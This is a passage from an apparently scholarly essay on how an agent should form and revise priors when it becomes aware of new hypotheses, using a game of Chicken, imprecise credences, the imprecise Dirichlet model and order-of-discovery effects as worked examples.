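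The first pair of arguments comes from Peter M. Brown and from Hilary Greaves and David Wallace. Before evidence arrives, an agent compares plans for responding to it. If Alice is about to hear whether the road is icy, she can work out what each plan would lead her to do in each possible situation and weight the results by her credences. The weighted result of a plan to condition is always at least as good as that of any other plan.

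She can't plan ahead for a discovery in this way, because to plan for thinking of a predictor who always dares, she must already have thought of him. Pettigrew avoids part of this problem by treating the plan as a disposition she needn't be aware of, or as a device other people use to judge whether she responded rationally. But calculating a plan's expected value also requires specifying which discovery she makes in each possible situation, and her old possibilities, "N and dares" and "N and swerves", don't include that information. The plans therefore have no expected values for her to compare, and the argument rules nothing out. Pettigrew calls this result Anything Goes.

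Someone could fill the gap by extending Alice's old prior to cover the discoveries she might make. The argument would then imply that she should keep all her old credences, because making a discovery would be like learning a tautology. N would stay at 1, leaving no credence for C. Pettigrew replies that this begs the question, because it assumes that the old prior is the right standpoint, which is the point in dispute.

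The second pair of arguments derives from one by David Lewis, and R. A. Briggs and Pettigrew developed the accuracy version. These arguments rule out plans that guarantee a loss. Suppose someone assigns probability 0.5 to Jan being on the left, and will move to 0.6 or 0.9 depending on what he discovers. Today he would accept 50p for a bet that pays £1 if she is on the left. Later he would buy it back for at least 60p, so he loses 10p or more whatever Jan's politics are.

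To avoid this, his present credences must be a weighted average of the ones he might move to. Pettigrew calls this the Weak Reflection Principle, and it demands very little. The same person could plan to move to 0.9 if he discovers that the left divides into socialists and communists, and to 0.1 if he discovers that the right divides into social and fiscal conservatives. Neither change makes any sense, but

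½ · 0.9 + ½ · 0.1 = 0.5

so the plan satisfies the principle. If plans are only devices for judging a response afterwards, the principle rules out nothing, because a critic can always invent a second planned response that balances the actual one.

The principle permits more than one reconstructed prior even for Alice, who began with N at 1. It allows some of the weights in the average to be 0, so she could plan to keep N at 1 after some other discovery and give that response a weight of 1. Her response to discovering C would then have a weight of 0, and she could plan to lower N to either 0.98 or 0.7. So p(C) could be either 0.02 or 0.3.

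The last two arguments, Dmitri Gallow's and its practical counterpart, do not rely on plans. According to both, an agent should adopt the credences that do best in expectation, where the expectation is calculated with its old credences and ignores any possibilities that new evidence has excluded. Awareness growth brings no new evidence, and on the usual measures of accuracy, any credences have the highest expected accuracy when the expectation is calculated with those same credences. In a refinement, the agent should therefore keep its old credences, a norm Pettigrew calls Conservatism.

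Conservatism is too strict for the filmgoer who raised her credence in "thriller" from 0.5 to 0.625 after thinking about easy and difficult language. If the penalty for inaccuracy is the square of the error, then by her old credence she expects a penalty of 0.25 for staying at 0.5 and about 0.27 for moving to 0.625. By her new credence, she expects 0.25 for staying and about 0.23 for moving. The argument favours the old credence only because the expected penalties are calculated from that credence. Pettigrew thinks awareness growth can cause a prior to lose its authority. Once that has happened to hers, she has no reason to accept the first comparison over the second.

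Gallow's argument doesn't apply to an expansion, because the old possibilities leave something out and so there is no complete list to average over.

| Method of argument | Result in a refinement | Result in an expansion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare the expected value of plans | Anything Goes | Anything Goes |
| Exclude plans that guarantee a loss | Weak Reflection Principle | Weak Reflection Principle |
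| Compare new credences by the old ones | Conservatism | Anything Goes |

Thinking of C is an expansion for Alice, so none of the six arguments limits p(C). But the arguments concern only how new credences must relate to old ones, and believers in uniqueness never expected the limits to come from that relation. Alice's time-0 evidence about how drivers behave can still make some weights unreasonable.

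### Changing weights without a discovery

If an agent isn't obliged to keep its prior, it might switch between permissible credences without learning or discovering anything. The forecaster who moved from 0.2 to 0.6 for rain was "flipflopping" in this way, and was less accurate than they could have been whether or not it rained. Pettigrew replied that staying at 0.2 isn't guaranteed to be better than changing, and the total penalties support this. Staying gives 1.28 if it rains and 0.08 if it doesn't, while changing gives 0.80 and 0.40.

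That answer covers Alice's first choice of a weight for C, because she couldn't have chosen one before she thought of C, but it doesn't cover later changes of mind. Suppose she settles on 0.3 and pays 30p for a bet that returns £1 if her opponent is crazy. She then switches to 0.02 for no reason and sells the bet for 2p, so she loses 28p whoever her opponent is. An updateless agent is supposed to judge the purchase and the sale together, as parts of one policy, and this policy is bad whatever weight she might have chosen. So even if several weights are permissible, she should choose one when she discovers C and keep it until she makes another discovery or finds a better principle for setting priors.

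### Picking the weight that suits the policy

Suppose every weight from 0.02 to 0.3 is permissible. Then both of Alice's policies can be rational, since the range includes weights above and below her threshold.

Evidence usually makes differences like this less important for agents that update. If two of them start at 0.02 and 0.3 and see evidence a thousand times as likely given C as given N, they move to about 0.95 and 0.998. Updateless agents keep their original weights. In many problems this makes no practical difference, because the best policy in advance is to act on the evidence as an updating agent would. It does make a difference in Chicken, where the predictor's move depends on the policy itself. An Alice who starts at 0.02 keeps daring, and one who starts at 0.3 keeps swerving.

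A wide range also lets her cheat. Once the predictor has dared, she would like to swerve. She can look through the permissible weights, choose 0.3, and claim that swerving was the best policy all along. Each step is allowed, but if she would always do this after a dare, a normal predictor can foresee it and will dare. She then swerves whenever anyone dares, just as she would if she had updated, and she never seriously considers the lower weights.

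Before the predictor moves, she may instead be tempted to choose a lower p(C). Her best policy has an expected utility of −0.2 if p(C) is 0.02 and −1 if it is 0.3. If she chose the value that made her prospects look best, she would always choose the lowest one available. This is wishful thinking, since her beliefs don't affect how common crazy predictors are.

In *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, Worsnip and Quanbeck (2023) argue that when the evidence permits more than one attitude, practical and moral considerations can determine which of them a person ought to have, all things considered. They call this view permissivist pragmatism. It draws on permissivism about outright belief, where a person either believes something or doesn't, and is hard to apply to a probability that Alice is going to multiply by a utility. If she chooses 0.2 over 0.05 because a crash would be terrible,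 she counts how bad the crash would be twice, once in the probability and again in the utility.

Other players could exploit the range as well. A commenter on the essay by Macé and colleagues worried that agents would race to act crazy, so that others would rebuild their priors with "significant probability mass" on craziness and give in. The reply was that an opponent gains by this only if he makes an agent aware of something it would have wanted to know about from the start. This is a good reply if uniqueness is true, because the opponent can bring C to Alice's attention but can't alter the weight it deserves. If many weights are permissible, a frightening enough performance might also push her towards the top of the range, and she couldn't say he had led her into a mistake.

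### Safeguards

One safeguard is for Alice to commit to a rule before she knows which hypotheses it will apply to. Under interpersonal permissivism, her own way of weighing evidence is already something like such a rule. Otherwise she has to choose one, and several may be permissible.

Suppose she decides always to take the middle of the permissible range, because weights near the ends are the most likely to be unreasonable. The midpoint between 0.02 and 0.3 is 0.16, so she should swerve when dared. But she could just as well take the geometric mean of the odds, which run from 1:49 to 3:7. That gives a probability of about 0.086, so she should dare. Both are sensible ways to find a middle. If she hasn't chosen between them before thinking of C, the rule gives her very little protection.

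She could also require herself to defend the weight without mentioning the decision. A simple test is to imagine that a crash is worth −100 instead of −10. If her estimate of p(C) changes, she was letting the stakes affect it. A stricter test is to tell Bob everything she knew at time 0, except the payoffs and what the predictor did, and ask him for a number. She has to accept his first answer, because if she also asks Carol and picks the answer she prefers, her preferences are again influencing the estimate.

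This test removes the bias but may not narrow the range, since Bob might also find 0.02 and 0.3 equally reasonable. Even so, looking for reasons of this kind can make the disagreement irrelevant to Alice's choice. If the record of other drivers rules out any weight above 0.08, every remaining weight is below the threshold of 1/10, and Alice should dare whichever she picks. Permissivism affects her choice only when the permissible weights lie on both sides of the threshold.

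When they do, she could keep the whole range from 0.02 to 0.3 as her hindsight prior. The range describes her position more honestly than a single number would, and it stops her from choosing 0.3 just because she wants to swerve. But it doesn't settle what she should do, because each policy is better under some of the weights. She could also still cheat by setting the top of the range at 0.09, which would make daring better under every weight, so she has to defend the ends of the range as carefully as she would a single weight.

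## Using a set of priors when no single weight is justified

If Alice keeps the whole range of weights for C, from 0.02 to 0.3, her hindsight prior is a set of probability functions instead of just one. Philosophers say an agent with such a set has imprecise credences.

### Building the set

The simplest method is to keep the old ratios and let only the new hypothesis's share vary. Suppose Alice's old prior gave N 0.9 and the timid type 0.1. Each share d between 0.02 and 0.3 then gives one member of the set, running from the first column to the second:

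| | d = 0.02 | d = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N | 0.882 | 0.63 |
| Timid | 0.098 | 0.07 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| N divided by timid | 9 | 9 |

Alice can say exactly how much likelier N is than the timid type, although she has no exact probability for either. But she has to keep the whole priors in her set, not just three separate ranges of probabilities. If she combined the lowest value for N with the highest for the timid type, C would get 0.272, which looks acceptable. But N would then be only 6.4 times as likely as the timid type, and no prior in her set has that ratio.

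Having a set of priors is different from being uncertain which member is right. If Alice spread her confidence evenly over the range, she could average over it and get a single number, 0.16. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, describes imprecision as indeterminacy, meaning that the agent's evidence and principles do not single out a value, and the agent would not find one by thinking more. He argues that for altruists who try to weigh all the consequences of their actions, any exact expected value would be arbitrary, because they are unaware of some outcomes and cannot describe others precisely enough to value them.

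The second of those problems hardly affects Alice, since even an unknown type of predictor must dare or swerve. But she may not know how often unknown types do each. Take the hindsight prior with N at 0.88, C at 0.08 and "some other type" at 0.04, and let f be the fraction of other types that always dare, while the rest always swerve. Then

U(dd) = −0.8 − 0.4f

U(ds) = −0.96 − 0.04f

and daring is better if f is below 4/9. One could set f at 1/2 because nothing favours either side, and Alice would then swerve. DiGiovanni rejects this kind of argument, because not knowing which way the unknown possibilities point is no reason to think they balance exactly. If f could be anything from 0 to 1, Alice has a set of priors even though her weight for C is exact.

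### Priors that differ because of something unnoticed

In some cases the set comes from what the agent is unaware of. Grant, Guerdjikova and Quiggin (2020), in *Ambiguity and Awareness*, imagine a policy-maker facing an epidemic, who can run a cheap hygiene campaign or impose a costly quarantine. The campaign's success depends on whether people comply, which she has considered, and on whether households are small, which she hasn't. Trials in other countries gave success rates that differ by more than chance, and she can't tell why. She could guess how closely her country resembles each of the others and take a weighted average, but she couldn't justify her guesses to someone who guessed differently, so she keeps the whole range of success rates.

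The campaign's chance of success is 7/11 if households are small and 9/26 if they are large. A policy-maker who was aware of household size, and gave small households a probability of 11/24, would combine them:

11/24 · 7/11 + 13/24 · 9/26 = 23/48, or about 0.48

Let a successful campaign be worth 1, a successful quarantine 1/2 and an uncontrolled epidemic 0. The quarantine works with probability 4/5, so its expected value is 0.4. If the unaware policy-maker judges each option by the prior least favorable to it, the campaign's expected value is 9/26, or about 0.35, so she imposes the quarantine, whereas the fully aware policy-maker runs the campaign.

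In the general model, Grant and colleagues start from the single prior that a fully aware agent would have. They condition it on each combination of truth values for the propositions the actual agent is unaware of. The actual agent's set consists of the resulting priors and all their weighted averages. One such proposition gives at most two priors before averaging, and three give at most eight.

When the agent learns something it could already conceive of, it conditions each prior in the set separately. When it becomes aware of a new proposition, each of its states splits in two, and each pair of priors that differed only over that proposition merges into a weighted average. An agent that starts with eight basic priors therefore has four after becoming aware of one proposition, two after a second, and one after a third.

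Merging requires weights, such as the 11/24 for small households. Grant and colleagues simply call that figure correct, though they note that the policy-maker could estimate it from representative data. Without such data, she would still have no single prior, even though she would know why the trials disagreed. The model also assumes one complete language that contains everything the agent will ever think of. In *Do You Know What I Mean?*, Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin (2025) work out when languages of differing awareness can fit into a joint one.

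A bigger limitation for Alice is that the model covers refinement but not expansion. Her old prior was precise, with N at 1, and became a set only when she thought of C. Grant, Guerdjikova and Quiggin note in *Ambiguity and awareness* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, that this can happen in Dominiak and Tserenjigmid's model, where an agent that discovers a new state may have ambiguous beliefs about how likely it is.

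Once C is on her list, though, Alice can use the refinement model to find end points. Suppose that before time 0 she had read reliable records from two groups of towns. In one group 2% of drivers always dared, and in the other 30% did. She doesn't know what distinguishes the groups or which one her opponent comes from, so her range of 0.02 to 0.3 has a basis in evidence. If it then occurs to her that the second group all have racing tracks, she needs a time-0 probability x that her opponent's town has one:

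p(C) = 0.02(1 − x) + 0.3x

She should swerve when dared if x is above 2/7. She may find x easier to estimate than p(C), since she may well know how common racing tracks are.

### Getting an interval from a record

Walley's *Inferences from Multinomial Data* (1996) proposed a way to derive intervals from counts when the agent doesn't know the categories. His standard example is a closed bag of coloured marbles. Someone draws blue, green, blue, blue, green and red, and wants to know the probability that the next marble is red. She can't start by listing the colours in the bag, because she doesn't know them.

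Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model is easiest to understand as adding s imaginary observations to the n real ones. Let n_j be the number of real observations in category j, and let t_j be the fraction of the imaginary ones that fall in it. A single prior of the kind called Dirichlet fixes every t_j and gives

P(next is j) = (n_j + s · t_j) / (n + s)

The imprecise model fixes s but lets t_j take every value between 0 and 1. The probability then has these lower and upper bounds:

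n_j / (n + s) and (n_j + s) / (n + s)

With s = 1, the next marble is red with a probability between 1/7 and 2/7. Before any draws, the bounds are 0 and 1. After n draws, the interval has width s/(n + s), so it takes s draws to halve the initial width.

If Alice met 19 drivers before time 0 and all were normal, then n = 19 and n_j = 0 for C. With s = 1, p(C) lies between 0 and 1/20. Every t_j is above 0, so each prior in the set gives C positive weight. De Morgan's rule gave a probability of 1/20 to meeting any new type, which corresponds to assigning the whole imaginary observation to new types.

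This interval does not depend on the number of categories. Walley's upper bound for all crazy drivers together stays at 0.05 however many kinds Alice divides them into. By contrast, a rule that adds one imaginary observation to every category gives C a probability of 1/21, or about 0.05, when there is one normal category and one crazy one. If Alice divides crazy drivers into nine kinds, their total probability under this rule rises to 9/29, or about 0.31, and she switches from daring to swerving.

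The choice of s still matters. In the tutorial *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, Bernard (2006) explains why s should be neither too small nor too large. As s approaches 0, a single observation makes the agent practically certain that every later one will be the same. As s grows without limit, the interval stays at 0 to 1 whatever the agent observes. Bernard suggests 1 or 2, partly because intervals with s = 1 already contain the answers from several standard statistical methods. With 19 normal drivers, s = 2 raises the upper bound to 2/21 (about 0.095), just below Alice's threshold, while s = 3 raises it to 3/22 (about 0.14), above the threshold.

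The model doesn't preserve old ratios. If 17 of the 19 drivers were normal and 2 were timid, then with s = 1 the ratio of normal to timid ranges from 17:3 to 18:2. If Alice has good reason to hold it at 17:2, she can take only the interval for C from the model and divide the remaining probability in that ratio.

She also has to assume that her opponent is like a random draw from the drivers she has met. The model gives C, which she can now describe, the same interval as types she can't describe, because she has met no driver of either kind. Coolen and Augustin's *Learning from multinomial data* offers an alternative that treats described and undescribed new categories separately.

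### Three decision rules in Chicken

A set of priors doesn't tell an agent what to do without a rule for using it. With p(C) between 0.02 and 0.3, always daring is worth between −3 and −0.2, and swerving when dared is worth −1. Three common rules are:

- Worst-case maximisation, which picks the policy whose lowest expected utility is highest.
- Maximality, which permits a policy unless some other policy is better under every prior in the set.
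- E-admissibility, which permits a policy only if it is the best one under at least one prior in the set.

Worst-case maximisation makes Alice swerve, because −1 is better than −3. Maximality and E-admissibility permit both policies, since daring is better below 0.1 and swerving above it.

The two permissive rules can disagree when there are more than two options. Suppose Alice can also give up 0.1 units of utility to have a fair coin choose her policy before the game, in front of the predictor. This option's value is the average value of the two policies minus 0.1, or −0.6 − 5p(C).

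| Option | Value at 0.02 | Value at 0.3 | Worst case | Maximality | E-admissibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always dare | −0.2 | −3 | Rejects | Permits | Permits |
| Swerve when dared | −1 | −1 | Picks | Permits | Permits |
| Pay for the coin | −0.7 | −2.1 | Rejects | Permits | Rejects |

The coin beats swerving at a weight of 0.02 and beats daring at 0.3, so neither policy is better than the coin at every weight in the set. But the coin only gives Alice an average of the two policies, and she has to pay for it, so at every weight at least one of them is better than the coin. E-admissibility is the more sensible rule here because it excludes the coin, which is not the best option under any prior in her set.

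Even so, a set of priors settles many choices under all three rules. If someone offers Alice a free seat belt that halves the harm of a crash, daring with the belt is worth between −1.5 and −0.1. This overlaps with the range for daring without it, −3 to −0.2, but the belt is better under every prior. Comparing whole ranges would hide this, so she has to compare the options one prior at a time.

In this game, maximising the worst case means using the top of the range as p(C). A predictor who wants Alice to give way therefore only needs to persuade her that some weight above 0.1 is reasonable. Maximality requires her neither to give way nor to stand firm.

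### Arbitrary end points and intervals that never narrow

The end points 0.02 and 0.3 may be as arbitrary as any single number, but their exact values matter less. Alice could move the lower end anywhere below 0.1 and the upper end anywhere above it without changing any rule's verdict on her two original policies. An end point needs a careful defence only if it is close to the threshold. With 19 normal drivers, the verdict depends on whether s is 2 or 3, and Bernard's reasons for a small s are only a partial answer to someone who prefers 3.

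If Alice allows every weight between 0 and 1 to avoid arbitrary end points, evidence can never narrow the range. Suppose she sees something a thousand times as likely if the predictor is crazy. A starting weight of one in a million becomes about one in a thousand, but a small enough starting weight ends up as close to 0 as she likes, so the updated range still runs from 0 to 1.

The imprecise Dirichlet model also starts with a range of 0 to 1 for the next observation, but observations narrow the range because s limits how much weight each prior has relative to the data. If s could be a million, one prior would still give C a probability of nearly 1 after 19 normal drivers. Limiting s helps Alice only if she had a record before time 0, because an updateless agent doesn't use later observations to narrow the range. Without a record, her range would stay at 0 to 1, and maximality would permit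 both policies whether a crash were worth −1.5 or −1,000.

DiGiovanni thinks ranges should often be very wide, because what an agent can conceive of is weak evidence about what it can't. The hypotheses that occur to people are also a biased sample, since people tend to think of the ones they find interesting. He makes an exception where an agent understands the mechanisms well and has a consistent record of success in similar situations. He argues that altruists who try to compare effects on the whole future have neither. But Alice knows something about how drivers learn and has met 19 of them, so his argument gives her much less reason to widen her range.

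### When the set permits both policies

Alice has to dare or swerve, and some critics conclude from this that her options can't be incomparable. DiGiovanni replies that having to choose doesn't give her a reason for either choice. The altruists he discusses can turn to other reasons, such as honesty or compassion, when their estimates of total consequences don't rank two actions. Turning to other reasons doesn't help Alice as much, because the utilities in her game are supposed to include everything she cares about. If she uses maximality or E-admissibility, she must pick one of the permitted policies without a further reason or adopt another rule as a tie-breaker.

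Another suggestion is that Alice should follow her hunch if it is even slightly better than chance. DiGiovanni answers that a hunch is one more piece of evidence to weigh and can't break the tie by itself. He also doubts that people have direct evidence that their hunches about total consequences are any good. Alice may have such evidence for her hunches about drivers. If she had correctly guessed which of the 19 would turn out to be reckless, her hunch would deserve some weight, but it should then already have narrowed her range.

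Some critics say that precise credences lead to better decisions. The epidemic example seems to support this, since the quarantine was worth 0.4 and the campaign 0.48, but the 0.48 comes from a prior that only the fully aware policy-maker has. The unaware policy-maker could have guessed a single number, but a guess below 0.4 would also have led her to the quarantine. DiGiovanni replies that such critics assume a precise standard when they judge which decisions are better.

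### Choosing the whole policy at time 0

A more serious objection is that an agent with a set of priors may act inconsistently over time. Suppose Alice has registered the policy of always daring, and each change to her registration lowers her payoff by 0.1. Maximality permits her to change to swerving when dared, and later to change back. If she does both, she ends up with her original policy and a payoff 0.2 lower, whatever p(C) is. This is a money pump, a series of individually acceptable trades that leads to a certain loss.

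DiGiovanni replies that the argument depends on decision-tree separability, the principle that the rational choice at a given point depends only on the choices and outcomes still ahead. An updateless agent already rejects this principle when it pays Omega. At time 0, a plan to change the registration twice is 0.2 worse under every prior than a plan to leave it unchanged, so maximality excludes the plan to change it twice.

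Worst-case maximisation can cause inconsistency too. Suppose Alice knows that a third of drivers are timid but has no idea how the rest divide between normal and crazy. She wins a prize if her opponent is normal. If he isn't, she can bet on whether he is timid or crazy, and wins the same prize if she is right. In advance, planning to bet on crazy wins with probability 2/3 however the other drivers divide, while planning to bet on timid could win with probability as low as 1/3. So she plans to bet on crazy. She then learns that he isn't normal and conditions every prior on this. The probability that he is crazy now ranges from 0 to 2/3, and the probability that he is timid from 1/3 to 1, so under the worst-case rule she now bets on timid.

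Grant and colleagues describe three ways in which economists deal with preference reversals. Some restrict the preferences an agent may have so that reversals don't arise. Others accept the reversals. Others give up consequentialism, the condition that outcomes in excluded states don't affect the choice. An updateless agent also gives up consequentialism, so it keeps its bet on crazy.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Resource guide*, considers whether an agent that avoids such losses is just behaving as if it had a single prior. Often it is. If Alice always dares, an observer could explain her behaviour by a p(C) of 0.05. But she isn't committed to 0.05 in other decisions or when she next rebuilds her prior, whereas an agent that really had that prior would need a reason to depart from it.

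Awareness growth is harder to plan for because, as Steele and Stefánsson point out, agents can predict that it will happen but not what they will become aware of. Grant and colleagues require consistent preferences only while awareness stays the same.

This makes Alice vulnerable to the money pump again. Suppose she thinks of a rare new type of predictor, rebuilds her set of priors, finds that it still permits both policies, and pays 0.1 to switch to swerving when dared. Then she thinks of another rare type, rebuilds the set again, and pays 0.1 to switch back. She compares whole policies from time 0 each time, but the rule that Macé and colleagues favour limits her to policies consistent with what she has already done. By the second discovery she has paid the first fee, so she can no longer choose the policy of never switching.

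Alice can prevent this by deciding in advance that, when her awareness grows, she will change her policy only if the new one is better under every prior in the rebuilt set. She doesn't need to know what she will discover to adopt this rule, and it keeps her from switching between policies that her set does not rank. She may still change twice if one discovery moves her whole range above the threshold and a later one moves it below. But an agent with a single hindsight prior would do the same, so the double change comes from open-mindedness rather than from having a set.

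She shouldn't apply this rule to the plan she had before she thought of C. With a range of 0.02 to 0.3, no change is better under every prior, so under the rule she would keep daring because of a plan she made when N was the only type she knew. She should choose afresh when she thinks of C and apply the rule from then on.

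## Testing whether the order of discovery matters

Alice will probably think of more types after the crazy predictor, and she will rebuild her hindsight prior each time she does. Suppose her twin, Beth, knew the same things at time 0, uses the same rule for adding hypotheses, and thinks of the same types in a different order. If the twins end up with different priors, the order of discovery must be the cause, and nothing they knew at time 0 would justify the difference.

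### A fixed share for each new hypothesis

Suppose the twins give each new hypothesis a probability of 1/3 and keep the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities. Reverse Bayesianism permits this because, as Chakravarty and colleagues stress, it doesn't fully determine the new probabilities.

Both twins start out certain of N. Alice thinks first of C, who always dares, and then of D, a cheat who tampers with the brakes of any unguarded car. Beth thinks of D first. Each predictor belongs to only one type.

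| | Alice (C, then D) | Beth (D, then C) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N | 4/9 | 4/9 |
| C | 2/9 | 3/9 |
| D | 3/9 | 2/9 |

After one discovery, N has 2/3 and the new type has 1/3. The second discovery reduces each by a third, to 4/9 and 2/9, and gives the newest type 1/3. Suppose the twins have time for one precaution before the game. A stronger bumper saves 9 units of utility against C, and guarding the car overnight saves 9 units against D. For Alice, the bumper is worth 2 and guarding the car is worth 3, so she guards the car. For Beth, the values are reversed, so she fits the bumper.

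More discoveries make the bias worse. If Alice thinks of five types in this way, she will consider the last about five times as likely as the first, only because she thought of it last.

Smaller shares reduce the effect but don't remove it. If C always enters with a share of c and D with a share of d, the ratio of D to C is larger when D comes second, by a factor of

1 / ((1 − c)(1 − d))

This is 9/4 for shares of 1/3 and about 1.04 for shares of 0.02. Even a small difference can change a decision near a threshold. In the basic game of Chicken, let C enter with a share of 0.095 and the timid type, who always swerves, with a share of 0.1:

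| | C first | Timid type first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N | 0.8145 | 0.8145 |
| C | 0.0855 | 0.095 |
| Timid | 0.1 | 0.0905 |
| Value of always daring | −0.855 | −0.95 |
| Value of swerving when dared | −0.9 | −0.9095 |
| Better policy | Always dare | Swerve when dared |

A normal predictor who wanted Alice to give way could therefore mention timid drivers to her before he mentioned crazy ones.

The bias arises because a fixed share treats C and D as if they were independent and could both be true. That assumption would be right for two opponents, Rosa and Tom. If Rosa has a 0.2 chance of being crazy and Tom independently has a 0.1 chance, the probabilities are 0.72 for neither, 0.18 for Rosa alone, 0.08 for Tom alone and 0.02 for both. These probabilities are the same whichever possibility Alice thought of first.

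But a single predictor can't be both C and D. If C enters with a share of 0.2 and D with 0.1, the rule adds the 0.02 for "both" to whichever type came second. C gets 0.18 and D gets 0.10 if C came first, but C gets 0.20 and D gets 0.08 if D came first.

### Fixed relative weights

Alice can avoid the bias by comparing each new type with N instead of giving it a share of the total. Let N have a weight of 1, C a weight of 0.25 and D a weight of 1/9. To get a probability, she divides each weight by the total weight of the types on her list. With C alone added, N has 0.8 and C has 0.2. With D alone added, N has 0.9 and D has 0.1. With both, the total is 49/36, and the probabilities are the same in either order:

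| | Fixed shares, C first | Fixed shares, D first | Fixed weights, either order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.735 |
| C | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.184 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.082 |

A hypothesis of weight w takes a share of w/(W + w), where W is the total weight already on the list, so its share gets smaller as the list gets longer. D would take 0.1 if it were added first, but takes only 0.082 after C. Alice could also get the last column by starting with the four probabilities for independent events, ruling out "both", and dividing the other three by 0.98.

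If the twins keep all their old ratios, they can reach the same prior in either order only by using fixed weights. When Alice adds C to a list containing only N, she sets the ratio of C to N, and she keeps it when she adds D. Beth adds D first, so she sets the ratio of D to N and keeps it when she adds C. If they finish with the same prior, it must contain both ratios, so Alice has to give D the same weight relative to N that Beth gave it before thinking of C.

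A record of earlier encounters can supply weights that don't depend on the order of discovery. Suppose Alice had met 17 normal drivers, one crazy driver and one cheat before time 0. De Morgan's rule gives the next driver a 17/20 probability of being normal and a 1/20 probability each of being crazy, a cheat or a new type. These probabilities are the same whether she met the crazy driver second or nineteenth.

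The rules that Schipper derives from choices between bets also treat different orders as equally likely in advance. Under De Morgan's rule, meeting the same type twice and then a new one has a probability of 1/6, as does meeting one type and then a second type twice. Kuipers's rule, with its parameter for novelty set at 2, gives the first sequence a probability of 1/6 and the second 1/12. Its predictions after a given set of counts still don't depend on the order, so an agent can reach the same predictions after two sequences that it didn't consider equally likely.

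### Splitting hypotheses in a different order

Order can also matter when the twins split old hypotheses into finer ones. Suppose Jan must be a socialist, a liberal or a conservative, and the twins know nothing about her politics. At first, neither twin can distinguish between these three possibilities.

Alice first learns to separate the left (socialists and liberals) from the right (conservatives), and she gives each side 1/2. She then learns to separate socialists from supporters of free markets, which splits the left, so she divides its 1/2 equally between socialists and liberals. Beth makes the same two distinctions in the opposite order. She gives socialists and supporters of free markets 1/2 each, then divides the second group's 1/2 equally between liberals and conservatives.

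| | Alice (left or right first) | Beth (socialist or free-market first) | Equal division from scratch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Socialist | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Liberal | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Conservative | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Both twins keep all the ratios between their old probabilities, but Beth would pay 40p for a bet that returns £1 if Jan is a socialist, and Alice wouldn't.

Fixed weights solve this only if each group's weight equals the total weight of its members. If socialists, liberals and conservatives each have a weight of 1, the left has a weight of 2, and Alice should have given it a probability of 2/3 from the start. She could not have known this before she could tell socialists from liberals, so she now has to change her old ratio of left to right, as Jan's friend changed his when he discovered two kinds of liberal.

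Beth's twin might have a good reason to keep her own ratio. If a survey taken before time 0 found that half the population was on the left, her 1/2 has a better basis than Beth's figure. Beth should then accept 1/2 for conservatives and reconsider her figure for socialists. In a refinement, the twins can't always keep both sets of old ratios, so they have to ask which ratios had a good basis.

### Starting from the complete list

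A more direct way to remove the effect of order is to use a rule that computes the prior from the agent's present awareness state alone, which is the kind of rule Macé and colleagues find attractive. Equal division from scratch is one such rule.

Uniqueness has a similar effect because, as Pettigrew notes, it makes an agent's earlier credences irrelevant. Twins with the same evidence and the same awareness state should then agree.

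A rule that starts afresh may break ratios the agent had good reason to keep. Equal division changes the left from as likely as the right to twice as likely, even if Alice has the survey. In Mahtani's coin example, it would give a fair coin a two-thirds probability of landing tails, because tails has two possible engravings. A good rule must therefore use both the list and the time-0 evidence, such as the fairness of the coin.

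The twins must also describe their list in the same way, or the order of discovery may still affect their priors. Steele and Stefánsson point out that "French" may be a basic proposition in one language, while "French or German" is basic in another. Similarly, Alice may regard "left" as a basic category, while Beth regards "socialist" as basic. A rule that divided probability among basic categories first would give them different priors, although they can now distinguish the same three positions. To avoid this, they need a rule that gives the same answer under both descriptions, or a reason to prefer one description.

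### When one prior lies behind every list

Fixed weights also let us remove a hypothesis from the final list, scale up the others, and compare the result with the probabilities held before that hypothesis was added. With weights of 1, 0.25 and 1/9, the final probabilities are 36/49, 9/49 and 4/49. If Alice removes D and scales up the other two, she gets 0.8 and 0.2, the probabilities she had before she thought of D. If she removes C, she gets 0.9 and 0.1, the probabilities Beth had before she thought of C.

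Fixed shares of 1/3 fail this test. If Alice removes C from her final list, N has 4/7 and D has 3/7, but Beth gave them 2/3 and 1/3 when they were the only types she knew.

To state the condition exactly, let P_S be the prior for a list S of incompatible hypotheses, all with positive probability. Whenever S is part of a longer list T, every hypothesis h in S must satisfy

P_S(h) = P_T(h) / P_T(S)

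where P_T(S) is the total probability that P_T gives to the hypotheses in S. In other words, the smaller prior is the larger one conditioned on the truth being somewhere in S.

If there is a longest list, M, then setting T to M in the formula gives every prior P_S from P_M alone. We only need to check the condition for lists that differ by one hypothesis, because removing hypotheses one at a time and rescaling gives the same result as removing them all at once.

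The condition is equivalent to having fixed weights. Alice gets the weights by dividing each probability in P_M by the probability of N. For any shorter list, she divides each member's weight by the list's total weight to get their probabilities.

Duncan Luce proved much the same result about choice in 1959. His choice axiom implies that the relative chance of picking one option over another doesn't depend on what else is on the menu. Each option then has a fixed weight, and the chance of picking it is its weight divided by the total weight of the menu.

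A well-known objection to Luce's axiom uses the example of a commuter who is equally likely to drive or take a red bus. If a blue bus that is otherwise identical starts running, the axiom gives each option a probability of 1/3, but one would expect the commuter to still drive half the time. The car corresponds to heads in the coin example, and the two buses correspond to the engravings on tails. Priors can therefore be consistent with one another and still contain the wrong weights.

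An agent that could keep discovering hypotheses forever may have no longest list of them. Suppose every hypothesis has a weight of 1. A list of n hypotheses then gives each a probability of 1/n, and removing any of them and rescaling gives the right prior for the shorter list. But there is no ordinary prior over the endless list, because the weights add up to infinity. Alfréd Rényi's 1955 theory of conditional probability spaces can represent such cases because it starts from conditional probabilities and allows the underlying measure to have an infinite total.

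If the weights were 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, they would add up to 2, and an ordinary prior would exist. Alice could assign these weights by complexity, but not by order of discovery, because Beth would then give the same types different weights.

Piermont proves a related result for an agent that refines its possibilities and learns evidence at the same time. In one of his examples, there are five possibilities, and the agent can at first distinguish only the first three from the last two. It goes through three stages:

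1. It gives each of the two groups 1/2.
2. It learns to separate the third possibility from the first two, and rules those two out. It now gives 1/3 to the third possibility and 2/3 to the last two together.
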